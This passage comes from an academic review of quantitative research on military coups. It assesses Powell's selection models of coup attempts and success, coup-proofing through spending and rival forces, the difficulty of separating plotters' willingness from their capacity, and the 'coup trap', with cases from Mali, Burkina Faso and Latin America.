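|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per soldier | Lowest to highest | .064 to .008 | Lower | 231 |
| Spending per soldier | Typical | .033 to .019 | Lower | 231 |
| Armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers | Typical | Down 31% | No significant effect | 49 |
| Paramilitary share of all forces | Typical | No significant effect | Down 31% | 231 |
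| Counterbalancing index | Typical | No significant effect | .69 to .36 | 83 |
| Effective number of ground forces | Rise (size not given) | No significant effect | .77 to .22 | 141 |
| Regime type | Mixed to fully democratic or autocratic | .058 to .011 | No significant effect | 231 |
| Regime type | Civilian to military | .027 to .055 | No significant effect | 231 |

Spending per soldier has the most consistent effect on attempts. The estimated probability of an attempt falls from .064 with the worst-funded army in the data to .008 with the best-funded, but no government could close that gap. The size of the changes implies that Powell entered spending as a logarithm. If so, doubling spending per soldier would lower a 3.3 per cent yearly risk to about 2.8 per cent. Spending also has to serve as a measure of both pay and equipment, because there are no reliable data on officers' complaints.

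The result for success contradicts the theory. Higher spending made attempts less likely to succeed (coefficient −0.262, significant at the 5 per cent level). Powell suggests that a well-funded army has more reason to resist a coup started by some of its members. This fits Singh's view that officers outside the plot largely decide the outcome. On this explanation, the same money affects the willingness of one group of officers and another group's chances of success.

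Rival forces show the opposite pattern to military hardware. They do not significantly reduce attempts, but attempts that face them succeed less often. The falls in success look large, but the evidence for them is weaker than for spending. All three estimates in the main models are significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent. The three measures also overlap, so they are not three independent tests.

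The fall from .69 to .36 is estimated from just 83 country-years, with a counterbalancing index from Belkin and Schofer that ends in 1986. By Powell's count, three-quarters of the index's values are interpolated between years with data. The fall from .77 to .22 is probably between extreme cases. With the reported coefficient of −0.311, one additional full-sized force would lower the chance of success from .77 to about .67, and it would take nearly five to reach .22.

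The paramilitary share is the best of the three measures because it covers the most years and reflects differences in size. Togo and Kenya, for example, score the same on a count of organisations because each had one ground-capable paramilitary organisation. But Togo's had 750 members and was less than a tenth of the size of the army, while Kenya's was a quarter of the size of the army.

Powell also tested two measures of purges and found no significant effect in either stage. One is the fall in the number of soldiers over three years, which also reflects demobilisation after the Cold War. The other records when ethnic groups lose political power, and is zero in nine-tenths of the data. Neither measures the removal of suspect officers very well, so the result does little to settle whether purges work.

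Powell's main case study, Zaire, fits the statistics less well than he suggests. Mobutu Sese Seko roughly doubled spending per soldier between 1966 and 1975 and built up several rival forces. By 1980 Zaire was in the top tenth of countries on two measures of structural coup-proofing. Powell cites the analyst Metz, who wrote that these forces "did not prevent coup attempts" but kept them from succeeding. Yet Powell points out that the supposed attempts were plots that nobody put into action. Under his own definition, then, Mobutu's Zaire had no failed coups. If the rival forces helped Mobutu, they did so by deterring attempts, an effect that the statistics do not show.

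### Income and growth

In Powell's full model, neither income nor growth has a significant effect on attempts. When he leaves out spending per soldier, income becomes significant in most of the models. A fall from the 80th to the 20th percentile of income then raises the chance of an attempt from .022 to .035. He concludes that earlier researchers, including Londregan and Poole, may have mistaken the effect of military funding for an effect of wealth.

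But rich countries can afford to spend more on each soldier, so spending may be one way income prevents coups. If so, holding spending constant removes part of income's effect. Powell accepts that wealth gives governments the means to protect themselves, and on that view poverty itself puts a country at greater risk.

The disagreement about growth is harder to explain. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 predictors, and growth passed their test while no military variable did. If Powell measured growth as a fraction, the largest effect within his margin of error is that a seven-point fall in growth raises a 4 per cent risk by about 0.3 percentage points. Gassebner and colleagues' estimate implies a rise of about one point. The two estimates cannot both be right about the average country, and Gassebner and colleagues' is more convincing because they tried a wider range of models.

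### The exclusion restriction

A selection model works best when at least one variable affects whether a coup attempt occurs but has no direct effect on whether it succeeds. Researchers call this condition an exclusion restriction because the variable appears in z, the predictors of an attempt, but not in x, the predictors of success. Without one, it is hard to separate a predictor's effect on success from its effect on which plots go ahead.

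To see why, consider the average value of e, the unrecorded advantages, among attempts that take place. It equals ρλ, where

λ = φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ)

and φ is the height of the normal curve. Success among actual attempts therefore depends on xβ and on ρλ. If x and z contain the same variables, the data can separate the two parts only because λ is a curve while xβ is a straight line. When attempts are rare, however, λ is almost straight too. Between attempt probabilities of .064 and .008, the range Powell reports for spending, it rises from 1.96 to 2.74 and never strays more than about 0.01 from a straight line.

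Powell's basic model has the same seven predictors in both stages. He also controls for the square and cube of the years since the last attempt, but the tables do not show whether these terms appear in both stages. Some of his other models drop predictors from the success stage. The counterbalancing model, for instance, leaves out military rule and the years since the last coup, and Powell gives no reason to think either is irrelevant to success. In his model of armoured vehicles, both are significantly related to success, though military rule only at the 10 per cent level.

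Sartori (2003), in *An Estimator for Some Binary-Outcome Selection Models Without Exclusion Restrictions*, explains that when strategic actors make linked decisions, the same variables naturally predict each one. This is true of coups, since plotters who think about their chances will consider everything that affects success before they act. When the predictors are identical, Heckman-type models depend entirely on assumptions about the distribution of the errors. Sartori warns against adding a variable to the first equation without a theoretical reason just to "boost" identification.

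Her own estimator replaces the exclusion restriction with the assumption that the error term is the same in both equations. That may be reasonable when one actor makes two similar decisions, but in a coup the plotters decide whether to start and other officers largely decide how it ends. An unrecorded grievance could therefore drive the plotters without making anyone else join them. Her assumption rules this out, so the estimator is a doubtful choice for coups.

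In *Selection Without Exclusion*, Honoré and Hu (2020) calculate the range of coefficients consistent with the data rather than a single estimate. They still assume that the errors are independent of the predictors, but they do not assume a particular distribution. They developed the method for the classical selection model, where the second outcome is a quantity such as a wage, so a coup researcher would have to adapt it.

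The best solution would be a variable that affects only the plotters' motives. Powell mentions that Mauritania's 2008 coup followed the dismissal of the heads of every branch of the armed forces. An impending dismissal gives an officer a strong reason to attempt a coup and might have little effect on whether his colleagues follow him. But researchers usually learn of such dismissals because a coup followed, and they have no comparable list of dismissals that did not lead to one.

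Powell's tables report neither ρ nor a test of whether it differs from zero, so readers cannot see how much the correction changed his results. A rough calculation suggests that the results do not depend heavily on the correction. In this range, λ falls by about 0.88 when zγ rises by one, so an error of 0.5 in ρ would shift a predictor's success coefficient by about 0.44 times its attempt coefficient. The shift is about 0.04 for spending per soldier, against an estimate of −0.262, and about 0.01 for the paramilitary share, against −0.096. The small number of attempts and rulers' choice of when to coup-proof threaten these findings more than the missing exclusion restriction does.

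### Later studies of rival forces

Later research on rival forces agrees only in part with Powell's dissertation, and his own article seems to differ from it.

| Study | Measure of rival forces | Effect on attempts | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell's article, as Jin reports it | Number of ground forces | None found | None found |
| Powell's article, as Jin reports it | Paramilitary forces | Fewer | Lower |
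| Powell's dissertation | Number of ground forces | None found | Lower (10 per cent level) |
| Powell's dissertation | Paramilitary share | None found | Lower (10 per cent level) |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Division of the military | Fewer, up to about two equal forces | No robust effect |
| De Bruin | Forces outside the military's chain of command | None found | Lower |

Jin's summary needs some caution because it also credits Böhmelt and Pilster with a finding on success that their own abstract contradicts, but it is probably right about the number of ground forces. Böhmelt and Pilster began their work because a recent study had found no effect of dividing the military on either attempts or outcomes, which matches Jin's account of the article. Powell's *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (2014) cites the article for the broader claim that structural coup-proofing reduces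 the ability to attempt a coup.

The article and the dissertation use overlapping data and the same kind of model, but they apparently disagree about which measure matters and at which stage. A result is fragile if it changes when an author adds eight years of data and alters the controls. The dissertation's finding that rival forces lower the success rate is still more credible than the rest of its results on these forces, because De Bruin's data and case studies also support it.

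Part of the disagreement may come from treating all plotters alike. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) collected data on coup leaders, public spending and officers' salaries in the Middle East and North Africa. They argue that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers are likely to attempt it, since the two groups differ in their incentives and capacities. A worldwide model with one coefficient for rival forces averages over both groups, so its estimate can change with the mix of plotters in the sample even if the effect on each group stays the same.

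### Civil war and regime type in two-stage studies

Civil war more clearly has opposite effects on attempts and success. Bell and Sudduth, in *The causes and outcomes of coup during civil war*, found that attempts are more likely during a civil war but significantly less likely to succeed. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, estimates the increase in attempts at about 82 per cent, which would raise a yearly risk of 4 per cent to about 7 per cent. A study of only successful coups would miss much of this pattern, because the two effects partly cancel out.

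The success rate may be lower only because war makes officers accept worse odds. With ρ at 0.5, a rise in the attempt rate from 4 to 7 per cent would by itself lower the success rate from 50 to about 45 per cent.

Bell and Sudduth also found that the risk of a wartime coup is much higher when the rebels are strong enough to threaten the government's survival. This counts against McMahon and Slantchev's claim that a larger outside threat makes a general more loyal. Officers may think a new leader would fight the war better, or expect to lose everything if the present one stays.

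*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups and other irregular changes of power, applies the two-stage approach to regime type. It concludes that the expected chance of success strongly influences whether plotters act, and that military regimes are the most vulnerable. The finding about military regimes agrees with Powell's, that military rule roughly doubles the chance of an attempt. The influence of expected success is harder to establish this way, because regime type affects both officers' willingness to attempt a coup and their ability to carry one out. It therefore cannot serve as an exclusion restriction, and a higher rate of attempts under military rule could come from either.

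Hendrickson used a related method, the bivariate probit, to study coup attempts together with the outbreak of civil conflict. This model also has two equations with correlated errors, but both outcomes are observed in every country-year. The data therefore show how often the two events coincide, and researchers can estimate ρ without inferring how coups that were never attempted would have turned out. Hendrickson combined the attempt equation from Powell's article with a standard model of civil conflict, using data from 1961 to 1999.

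The errors in the two equations had a positive and statistically significant correlation in every version, and the joint model fitted the data better than two separate ones. Something missing from both equations therefore raises the risk of both coup attempts and civil conflict. Hendrickson attributes this to social, political and economic problems that limit what a leader can do about either threat. A government with such problems may also be easier to overthrow once an attempt begins. That would make the errors in Powell's two equations correlated as well, which is a good reason for researchers to report the correlation (ρ) in their tables.

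## Whether willingness and capacity can be separated in the evidence

Nobody observes willingness or ability directly, so researchers have to infer them from whether an attempt took place, whether it succeeded, and some features of the country and its army. Separating the two is difficult because plotters consider their chances before they act, common indicators measure both willingness and ability, and plots that never become attempts mostly leave no record. A country without coups may also be one where few people want a coup or one that is well guarded against them.

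### Plotters who expect to fail do not try

If officers attempt a coup only when they think it can succeed, any change in their ability also changes how often they try. Suppose officers in two countries get one opening a year and judge their chances accurately.

| | Country A: angry, weak officers | Country B: calmer, stronger officers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success they require | 0.20 | 0.45 |
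| Chance in an ordinary year (96 in 100) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Chance in an unusual year (4 in 100) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attempts per 100 years | 4 | 4 |
| Expected successes per 100 years | 2 | 2 |

Both records match the world average, and no statistical model could distinguish A from B using only data on attempts and outcomes. But the two rulers should worry about different things. A's ruler would face an attempt every year if he disbanded his presidential guard and his officers' ordinary chance of success rose to 0.40. B's ruler would face one every year if he cut pay so far that his officers would settle for a chance of 0.20.

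Qi (2024) argues in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* that plotters act only when they have at least a 50 per cent chance of success. This threshold comes from treating the value of power and the loss from being executed as roughly equal, which Qi does because nobody can measure either. Success rates across regimes seem to support the argument. Attempts are more than seven times as frequent under military regimes as in democracies, but the success rate is 48 per cent under military regimes and 52 per cent in democracies. If plotters everywhere wait for similar odds, regimes that offer more opportunities will have more attempts but about the same success rate.

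The records of individual countries fit the 50 per cent rule less well. Since 1950 plotters have succeeded in nine of thirteen attempts in Haiti and in none of thirteen in Venezuela. If each attempt had even odds, the chance of thirteen straight failures would be about 1 in 8,000. Venezuelan plotters must have repeatedly misjudged their chances or accepted poor ones. Qi allows for irrational plotters and for officers who act to save themselves, but the more of these there are, the less the rule explains.

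Qi also estimated a selection model and found a correlation of 0.709 between the unrecorded causes of attempts and those of success, but the estimate is too imprecise (p = 0.445) to rule out no correlation. The model assumes that past coups affect attempts but not success, and neither part of this assumption is well supported. Past coups had no clear effect on attempts in Qi's own results, and Singh found that the outcomes of past coups do predict success.

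Plotters probably weigh their chances, since few people risk execution without some hope of winning. But if they judged those chances accurately and acted only when the odds were good, rival forces would deter attempts. De Bruin found that rival forces make attempts fail without making them rarer. Ability therefore influences the decision to try, but less strongly than Qi suggests.

### Indicators that measure both sides

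Powell uses spending per soldier to measure how content officers are, but acknowledges that it captures "contentment and quality". Researchers who study wars use the same figure to measure how good an army's troops are, which is a matter of ability.

Spending per soldier can also measure different things at different times within one country. It roughly doubled in Zaire under Mobutu, but the money shifted from training to graft, and by Powell's account the increase did little for the army's fighting capacity. The increase mostly made the army more content, whereas in a country that spent it on training, it would also have made the army more skilled. Data on equipment do not solve the problem, because spending and armoured vehicles were so highly correlated that Powell had to leave spending out of his model of armoured vehicles.

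Separate salary figures, like those Albrecht and Eibl collected, would help only partly. They could distinguish pay from equipment, but higher pay can affect both willingness and ability, since it can make officers less willing to attempt a coup and make other officers readier to resist one.

### Plots that leave no record

Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015*, sort events into successful coups, failed attempts, discovered plots and alleged plots. They are confident that their list of successes is complete, and they consider their coverage of failed attempts good but that of plots more questionable. Adding alleged plots to the data would not fill the gap, since governments invent some of them.

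The Cline Center's data include conspiracies, but only those that someone thwarted. Officers who planned a coup but gave up because they judged their forces too weak would be the best evidence of willingness without ability, but no dataset includes them.

When data leave out plots that never became attempts, a loss of ability can look like a loss of willingness. Suppose officers in one country start twenty plots in a decade and ten of them become attempts. The ruler then recruits more informers, and in the next decade only four of twenty plots become attempts. Attempts have fallen by 60 per cent, although just as many officers wanted a coup. A researcher who sees only the attempts might conclude that a pay rise in the same period made officers less willing.

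Officers can also get what they want without a coup. In October 1966 Zaire's high command forced Mobutu to dismiss his prime minister, Colonel Leonard Mulamba, and then made him agree not to give Mulamba the defence ministry. Powell writes that Mobutu became very fearful of a coup and began building up rival forces. The officers apparently had enough power to make a threat credible, but nothing they did counts as a coup attempt.

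The record of grievances has a similar gap. As Powell points out, international news outlets rarely report pay cuts and forced resignations, so most cases in which officers were angry but did nothing are missing.

### France and Syria

By 2003, neither France nor Syria had experienced a successful coup for more than thirty years. France's last was in 1958 and Syria's in 1970. Belkin and Schofer, writing that year, argue that specialists would still agree the risk was much higher in Syria, because it had the underlying conditions that make coups possible and France did not. Syria's rulers used patronage, rival forces and ethnic recruitment to keep the army in check, and conspiracies would probably have resumed if the rulers had stopped doing so.

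Belkin and Schofer tested whether a count of recent coups measures risk well. Rulers at risk should counterbalance more, so higher scores on a good measure of risk should go with more counterbalancing. In data on 124 countries from 1966 to 1986, countries with more coups in the previous ten years counterbalanced less, while those that scored higher on Belkin and Schofer's index of structural risk counterbalanced more. They conclude that researchers who rely on a count of coups probably treat some regimes as safe when they are at risk but protected by counterbalancing.

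They concede in a footnote that other explanations are plausible. For instance, coups may succeed where rulers neglected to counterbalance, or new rulers may need several years to build a guard. Either would produce the same result even if recent coups were a good measure of risk. Syria's history is more persuasive, because its frequent coups stopped after 1970 under rulers who worked hard to prevent them.

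The comparison of Syria and France separates underlying risk from prevention, but it does not separate willingness from ability in either country. In Syria, patronage made officers more content, rival forces made them less able to succeed, and ethnic recruitment probably did both. French officers may have either accepted civilian rule or expected civilians to defeat a coup. Belkin and Schofer tend to favour the second explanation. They think a coup is very unlikely in countries like France however alienated the soldiers are, and cite the Kapp putsch of 1920, when a general strike and violent revolts defeated plotters who had already occupied the German chancellery. The putsch is evidence that organised civilians can stop willing plotters, but not that French officers were willing.

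Rulers' behaviour offers some evidence about countries without coups. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) estimate the risks of coup and revolution from the leader's health and experience, the economy and existing institutions, and use these risks to predict how institutions change. They argue that leaders liberalise when the public is the greater threat and become more autocratic when the elite is. A ruler who suddenly tightens control may therefore be responding to the risk of a coup that never happened. But the estimated risk still combines willingness and ability. A ruler's illness, for example, could make officers more willing to act before a successor does, and could also make a coup easier to carry out by leaving nobody in firm command of the palace.

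### Recording who led the attempt

Data on coup leaders are useful because generals and captains differ both in what they want and in what they can do. But this also means that either difference could explain the gap in success rates between elite and combat officers.

The classification is also uncertain. Albrecht and colleagues attribute 60 per cent of attempts between 1950 and 2017 to combat officers, while De Bruin's data, which classify plotters by rank alone, give 46 per cent for the same years. Albrecht and colleagues also dropped a few events because they could not verify who the plotters were. If these were mainly small failures, the remaining data will overstate how often attempts succeed.

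Comparing coups by what the plotters wanted may do more to separate willingness from ability. Chin and colleagues found that poverty predicts coups that change the ruling group but not those that only replace the leader. If poverty simply made governments easier to overthrow, it should make both kinds more likely. People outside the ruling group may have more to gain from a coup in a poor country. Alternatively, poverty may help only outsiders to succeed, since insiders already have access to the palace. The finding therefore rules out the idea that poverty makes all coups easier, but not the idea that it makes some easier.

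### Sudden changes that affect only one side

The most promising research design would use an event that changes only willingness or only ability. Neither an across-the-board pay rise nor a new presidential guard qualifies, because each can affect both.

Compulsory retirement might be a better way to separate willingness from capacity. An officer who must retire next year has less to lose from a failed coup but still commands the same troops. If such officers joined plots more often than colleagues of similar age, rank and posting who had longer to serve, the difference would probably reflect willingness. Researchers could take the plotters' names from existing work on coup leaders, but they would also need complete lists of serving officers, which secretive governments are unlikely to publish.

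To study ability, a researcher could track coup attempts while part of a presidential guard is away for some months on a peacekeeping mission whose schedule was set abroad. The palace is easier to take during that time, while the army's pay and promotions stay the same. A rise in attempts would show that ability affects the decision to try. Only missions arranged well in advance would be useful, because a ruler who senses danger will keep the guard at home.

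### Estimating the game itself

Baker and colleagues instead estimated a formal model of coups directly on data from the Cline Center's list. Their model gives each country-year one value for the benefit of a coup and another for the strength of the regime. An attempt occurs whenever the benefit is above zero, and its success depends on both values.

One study reports that growth, income, democracy and the age of the regime affect coups mainly by changing the benefit of a coup. In a simulation, raising every country's democracy score by one standard deviation reduced the number of country-years with a coup from 398 to about 370. Raising coup-proofing by one standard deviation left the number at 398.

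The second result follows from the assumption that attempts depend only on the benefits of a coup. This assumption separates willingness from ability by ruling out any link between them, so a stronger regime cannot deter anyone in the model. Any predictor associated with fewer attempts therefore counts as lowering the benefit of a coup, even if it really works by making success less likely. If economic growth lets a ruler hire more guards and plotters give up as a result, the model will attribute the drop in attempts to a smaller benefit.

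The estimate for ability also has an unexpected sign. More coup-proofing was associated with weaker regimes, and in the simulation it raised the number of successful coups by about 16 per cent. Baker and colleagues suggest that vulnerable governments adopt more coup-proofing. This is likely, but it means the variable partly measures the danger of a coup instead of protection against one. A more useful result is that coup-proofing had an effect close to zero on attempts when the model also let it affect benefits, as in De Bruin's data.

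Thwarted plots cause a further difficulty. To estimate how well potential participants can judge the regime's strength, Baker and colleagues treat conspiracies as coups with very low participation. All 198 conspiracies failed by definition, because the Cline Center uses the category for thwarted plots. Excluding them would raise the success rate in the data from 45 to 59 per cent.

### Trial records, interviews and archives

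Detailed evidence from single cases comes closest to showing both willingness and ability. A trial can establish whom the plotters approached, who refused and why the plan stopped. If a colonel wanted to act but gave up when the tank commander said no, his willingness and his lack of ability are both on record. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 gave up because they feared that their troops would disobey, and nothing suggests that they had stopped wanting power.

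Each kind of record has its own bias. In trial records, prosecutors may exaggerate a plot, and defendants have reason to deny that they wanted one. Interviews can reach people who abandoned a plot and never faced charges, but these people may remember acting on principle when they were being cautious, as Ayub Khan may have done in Pakistan. Letters and minutes written before the outcome avoid hindsight, but they are available mainly where somebody kept them and a later government opened the files. A historian who finds all three for the same plot can compare them, but such cases are too few and too unusual to represent all countries.

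### A tool for reasoning or a quantity to measure

The distinction between willingness and ability is worth keeping even if it cannot be measured precisely. Countries A and B have the same record of coup attempts, but a pay cut is the greater danger in one, while a weaker guard is the greater danger in the other. An adviser who looked only at attempts would miss this. Researchers who use the distinction must also specify whose willingness they mean, the plotters' or that of the officers who might resist them.

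There is a strong case that country-year statistics cannot separate willingness from capacity. Powell concludes that factors affecting disposition reduce coup attempts, while factors affecting ability reduce their success. But in his results, spending per soldier, his main measure of disposition, reduces both attempts and success. A factor can also reduce attempts without changing disposition, because plotters who expect to fail may not try. With present data, nobody can score each country's willingness and ability separately for each year without assuming much of the answer.

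Good records can separate willingness from capacity in a single plot, and a shock that changes only one of them could show how it affects attempts across many countries. Without such evidence, a researcher who finds that something makes attempts rarer needs a reason to think it left the plotters' chances unchanged before calling it a cause of lower willingness.

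## Why past coups predict future coups

A few countries account for a large share of all coups. Qi counts 23 attempts in Bolivia between 1950 and 1984, 20 in Argentina over a similar period and 17 in Sudan, while South Africa has had none since 1950. Bolivia and Argentina had about 30 per cent of the 145 attempts in the Americas up to 2010. A country that has had a coup is more likely to have another, a pattern that political scientists call the coup trap. They agree more on the pattern than on its cause. A coup may make officers more willing to try again, or it may show them how to succeed. It may also have no effect of its own, if the country's politics, economy or army would have produced several coups anyway.

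### Poverty and the original coup trap

In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. Because poverty may cause coups and coups may cause poverty, they modelled the two together. They found that poorer countries had significantly more successful coups, and that a coup made further coups more likely even after accounting for its links with low income. Coups had little effect on later income growth.

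The Globalist cites a "classic study", evidently this one, as finding that each doubling of income per person cut the chance of a successful coup by 40 to 70 per cent, depending on the region. The article describes the trap partly as a loop in which instability slows growth and the resulting poverty leads to more coups.

Londregan and Poole found little evidence that coups cause poverty, but later research supports the idea. In *Uncertain Times*, Grier, Grier and Moncrieff estimate that a successful coup lowers income per person by 10 to 12 per cent within five years, largely through less investment, weaker rule of law and more repression. But this loss is too small to explain the coup trap. If each doubling of income cuts the risk of a coup by 40 to 70 per cent, a 12 per cent fall in income raises it by only about 10 to 25 per cent. A 2 per cent yearly chance of a successful coup would become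 2.2 to 2.5 per cent, a far smaller rise than researchers find after a coup.

### How the risk falls with time

Powell estimates that a country has a .38 chance of a coup attempt the year after a coup. The chance falls to .17 after five years without an attempt, .049 after ten and .0001 after thirty. Time since the last attempt significantly predicted new attempts in every version of his model.

A falling curve like this can appear even if coups do not cause coups. Suppose that 80 out of 100 countries have a 1 per cent risk every year and the other 20 have a 16 per cent risk, which gives an average of 4 per cent, and that no country's risk ever changes. Four in five coups will occur in the 20 risky countries, so most countries that have just had a coup will be risky ones. As quiet years pass, the safe group makes up a growing share of the countries that have stayed quiet, so the average risk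 among them falls.

| Time since the last coup | Powell's estimate | Illustration where coups have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| The year after | 38% | 13% |
| After 5 quiet years | 17% | 11% |
| After 10 quiet years | 4.9% | 7.5% |
| After 30 quiet years | 0.01% | 1.4% |

Powell's curve is much steeper than the one in the illustration, and his model already controls for income, regime type and military spending. Both facts suggest that coups themselves make later coups more likely, or that the conditions that lead to coups are temporary.

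Both ends of his curve are doubtful, however. If the risk fell smoothly between his figures, about nine in ten attempts would be followed by another within ten years. But Powell and Thyne list 457 attempts in 94 states up to 2010. The last attempt in each state had no successor on the list, so at most 79 per cent of attempts were followed by another, even with no time limit. His figure of .38 is therefore probably too high for an average country after a coup.

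The estimated risk of .0001 looks too low. Qi's list has no attempt in Bolivia after 1984, but there was one in June 2024, days after President Luis Arce dismissed the head of the military. World Politics Review's *Military Coups Aren't the Real Threat to Latin America's Democracies* (2024) calls the attempt "a relic of a past era". One case cannot refute the estimate, but such attempts should be very rare if the risk is only 1 in 10,000.

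### Separating the effect of a coup from lasting conditions

Researchers have no data on many national traits that matter, such as how far officers in an army trust one another, so they can't control for them directly. Comparing each country only with itself over time accounts for the traits that never change. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 predictors of coup attempts. When they compared countries within the same region, having had a previous coup added an average of 1.3 percentage points to the monthly risk of an attempt, but the effect disappeared when they compared countries only with themselves.

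This comparison is biased against finding an effect of past coups, so it is weaker evidence for lasting traits than it looks. The period "before any coup" always ends with a coup, which counts towards that period's rate. A country that became independent in 1960 and had its first coup in 1963 enters the data with one coup in four years, a rate of 25 per cent a year, when it supposedly had no experience of coups. Its rate in later years will usually be lower. Gassebner and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the result, which is that the variable hardly changes within a country, since it can switch from no to yes only once.

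The time since the last coup is more informative because it changes constantly. The three terms that measure it remained jointly significant in most of the within-country regressions, so a country's risk changes with the time since its last coup. A permanent trait such as geography or colonial history cannot explain this, but a condition that lasts several years could. A long insurgency, for example, might cause two coups three years apart without the first contributing to the second.

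### How one coup could lead to another

A coup can increase officers' willingness to attempt another. The new ruler has no better legal claim to office than any other officer who could seize it, so anyone who hesitated to break the constitution has less reason to hesitate now. Popular support may hide this at first, but as Ben Hammou writes in allAfrica, support for a coup can erode when the new rulers fail to deliver. Officers who backed the old government may expect dismissal and so have less to lose by acting. Those who took power get used to governing, and an officer who has run a ministry knows what office is worth and gives up more by returning to the barracks.

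A coup can also increase ability, because its organisers learn which units matter and which colleagues keep their word. Gassebner and colleagues add that a recent coup shows other officers that plotters can coordinate in secret. This matters a great deal if, as Singh argues, most officers side with whoever they expect to win.

In *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, Lehoucq (2026) examined cases in which his statistical model predicted an overthrow that never came. He found an "atmosphere of crisis" in which people widely expected an unpopular president to fall soon, and plotters took advantage of the uncertainty. This expectation could help a coup succeed even if nobody's grievances had grown, though an unpopular president also gives officers more reason to act.

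Divided armies are harder to classify. Harkness (2018) found in *Statistical Tests* that African countries had nearly four times as many coup attempts as others if they built ethnic armies where the officer corps was already diverse. If the winners of a coup rebuild the army around their own group, that coup has helped cause the next one, but if a civilian president did so soon after independence, the ethnic army is a common cause of all the coups that follow. An ethnic army affects both willingness and ability, because excluded officers have a grievance and a ready group of colleagues who share it.

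### After failed and successful coups

Failed coups help distinguish these explanations, because a failure should discourage officers who are weighing their chances but does little to remove their grievances.

| Explanation | After a successful coup | After a failed coup |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting national conditions | Risk stays high | Risk stays equally high |
| Greater willingness | Risk rises, because the new ruler lacks legitimacy and has made enemies | Risk rises, because the old grievance remains and reprisals add new ones |
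| Greater ability | Risk rises, because officers have seen that a coup can work | Risk falls, because the organisers are dead or in prison and others saw them lose |

Powell cites a 1991 study of Africa by Lunde, which found that both failed and successful coups could lead to further ones. This suggests that ability alone does not explain why coups recur. It does not show that failure made anyone more willing to attempt a coup, since lasting conditions would also produce repeated attempts. Some rulers also use a failed coup to strengthen their hold on power, which further complicates the comparison between failed and successful coups.

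Ability seems to affect the outcome of later attempts. Singh's finding that past outcomes predict success fits this, since officers may use past results to guess which side will win. Powell's results are less consistent. The time since the last coup was significantly related to success in only one of the five main models that included it. When he left out spending per soldier, the relationship was significant in four of five models, with attempts more likely to succeed soon after a previous coup. Greater willingness alone should make attempts less likely to succeed, because officers who are keener to act will accept worse odds.

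Recent coups probably predict further attempts partly because they add grievances and partly because they happen in countries already at risk. A recent success probably also makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, but the evidence for this is weaker because it depends on the few hundred attempts in the data and on which controls the researcher chooses.

### Mali and Burkina Faso

Mali and Burkina Faso each had two successful coups within nine months. In August 2020, Malian officers including Colonel Assimi Goïta overthrew President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta. Under pressure from neighbouring states, they accepted an interim president, Bah N'Daw, with Goïta as his deputy. In May 2021 N'Daw announced a cabinet that left out two of the officers behind the coup. Soldiers arrested him the same day, and Goïta took his place.

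In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba overthrew President Roch Kaboré in January 2022, blaming him for failing to contain jihadist insurgents. The insurgents kept gaining ground. That September Captain Ibrahim Traoré removed Damiba and made much the same complaint about him.

The first coup in Mali clearly contributed to the second. It gave a group of colonels a motive, because they now held government posts they could lose, and it left them in command of the soldiers who had just taken the capital. N'Daw had formal authority over the colonels, but they had far more force than he did. If the officers had never taken power in 2020, a cabinet reshuffle would hardly have threatened them in this way.

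Burkina Faso is a weaker case for the trap. The war had angered frontline troops under Kaboré and would probably have angered them under any leader, so a lasting condition could explain both coups. But the January coup probably made the September one easier. Damiba had seized power and justified it by promising security, so a captain could use the same argument against him, and every officer had recently seen a president fall. Ben Hammou sees a feedback loop in the region, in which war helps bring juntas to power and their failure to win it turns lower-ranking officers against them.

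Researchers and journalists discuss these two countries partly because their coups came so close together, so these cases cannot show how common such repeats are. Niger's junta faced a similar insurgency and lasted three years before the attempt of August 2026.

### How Latin American countries escaped

Several Latin American countries escaped the coup trap, which suggests that fixed national traits are not its only cause. In *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán (2014) studied 18 countries across the twentieth century and found that a recent coup raised the risk of another, but that open political competition ended the cycle. Where competition was closed, presidents faced a high risk after a coup, which declined over time. The risk was lower on average and roughly constant under open competition. Coups did not vary with a country's level of development, which conflicts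 with Londregan and Poole's emphasis on poverty, though incomes vary less within one region than across the world.

One objection is that armies may permit open elections only after they have lost the will or the strength to intervene, so that elections result from escaping the coup trap. Lehoucq's case studies partly answer this objection. His book covers more than 320 coups between 1900 and 2014, slightly less than half of them successful, and treats coups as the work of coalitions of officers and civilians. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attacks on their authority and then negotiated a way out through elections. Their opponents were evidently still willing to use force. Elections gave civilians who were out of power a way to win power without the army's help, which raises the value of the status quo.

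Mexico and Nicaragua escaped repeated coups without becoming democracies. Their rulers purged rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled civilian opponents, and built dictatorships that lasted for decades. The purges mainly reduced opponents' ability to stage a coup, while the favours mainly reduced their willingness. A ruler who tries this has to survive the purge, and Lehoucq's two examples, being successes, include only rulers who did.

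Countries that have escaped coups can have them again. Chile had been under civilian rule for about four decades when the army overthrew Salvador Allende in 1973. Lehoucq's model of successful coups failed to predict about a fifth of them. Half of the coups it missed came out of severe conflicts between the elected branches of government, and many of these conflicts were also struggles between left and right.

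### Whether coups spread across borders

After soldiers seized power in Niger in 2023, most commentators mentioned Mali and Burkina Faso. The idea that a coup in one country encourages officers in the next is separate from the coup trap, but it is hard to test for the same reason, which is that coups can cluster without influencing one another. Suppose coups are ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe. A coup in Latin America is then about ten times as likely as one in Europe to be followed soon by another in the same region, even if officers ignore events abroad. A world recession can also produce coups in several countries at once.

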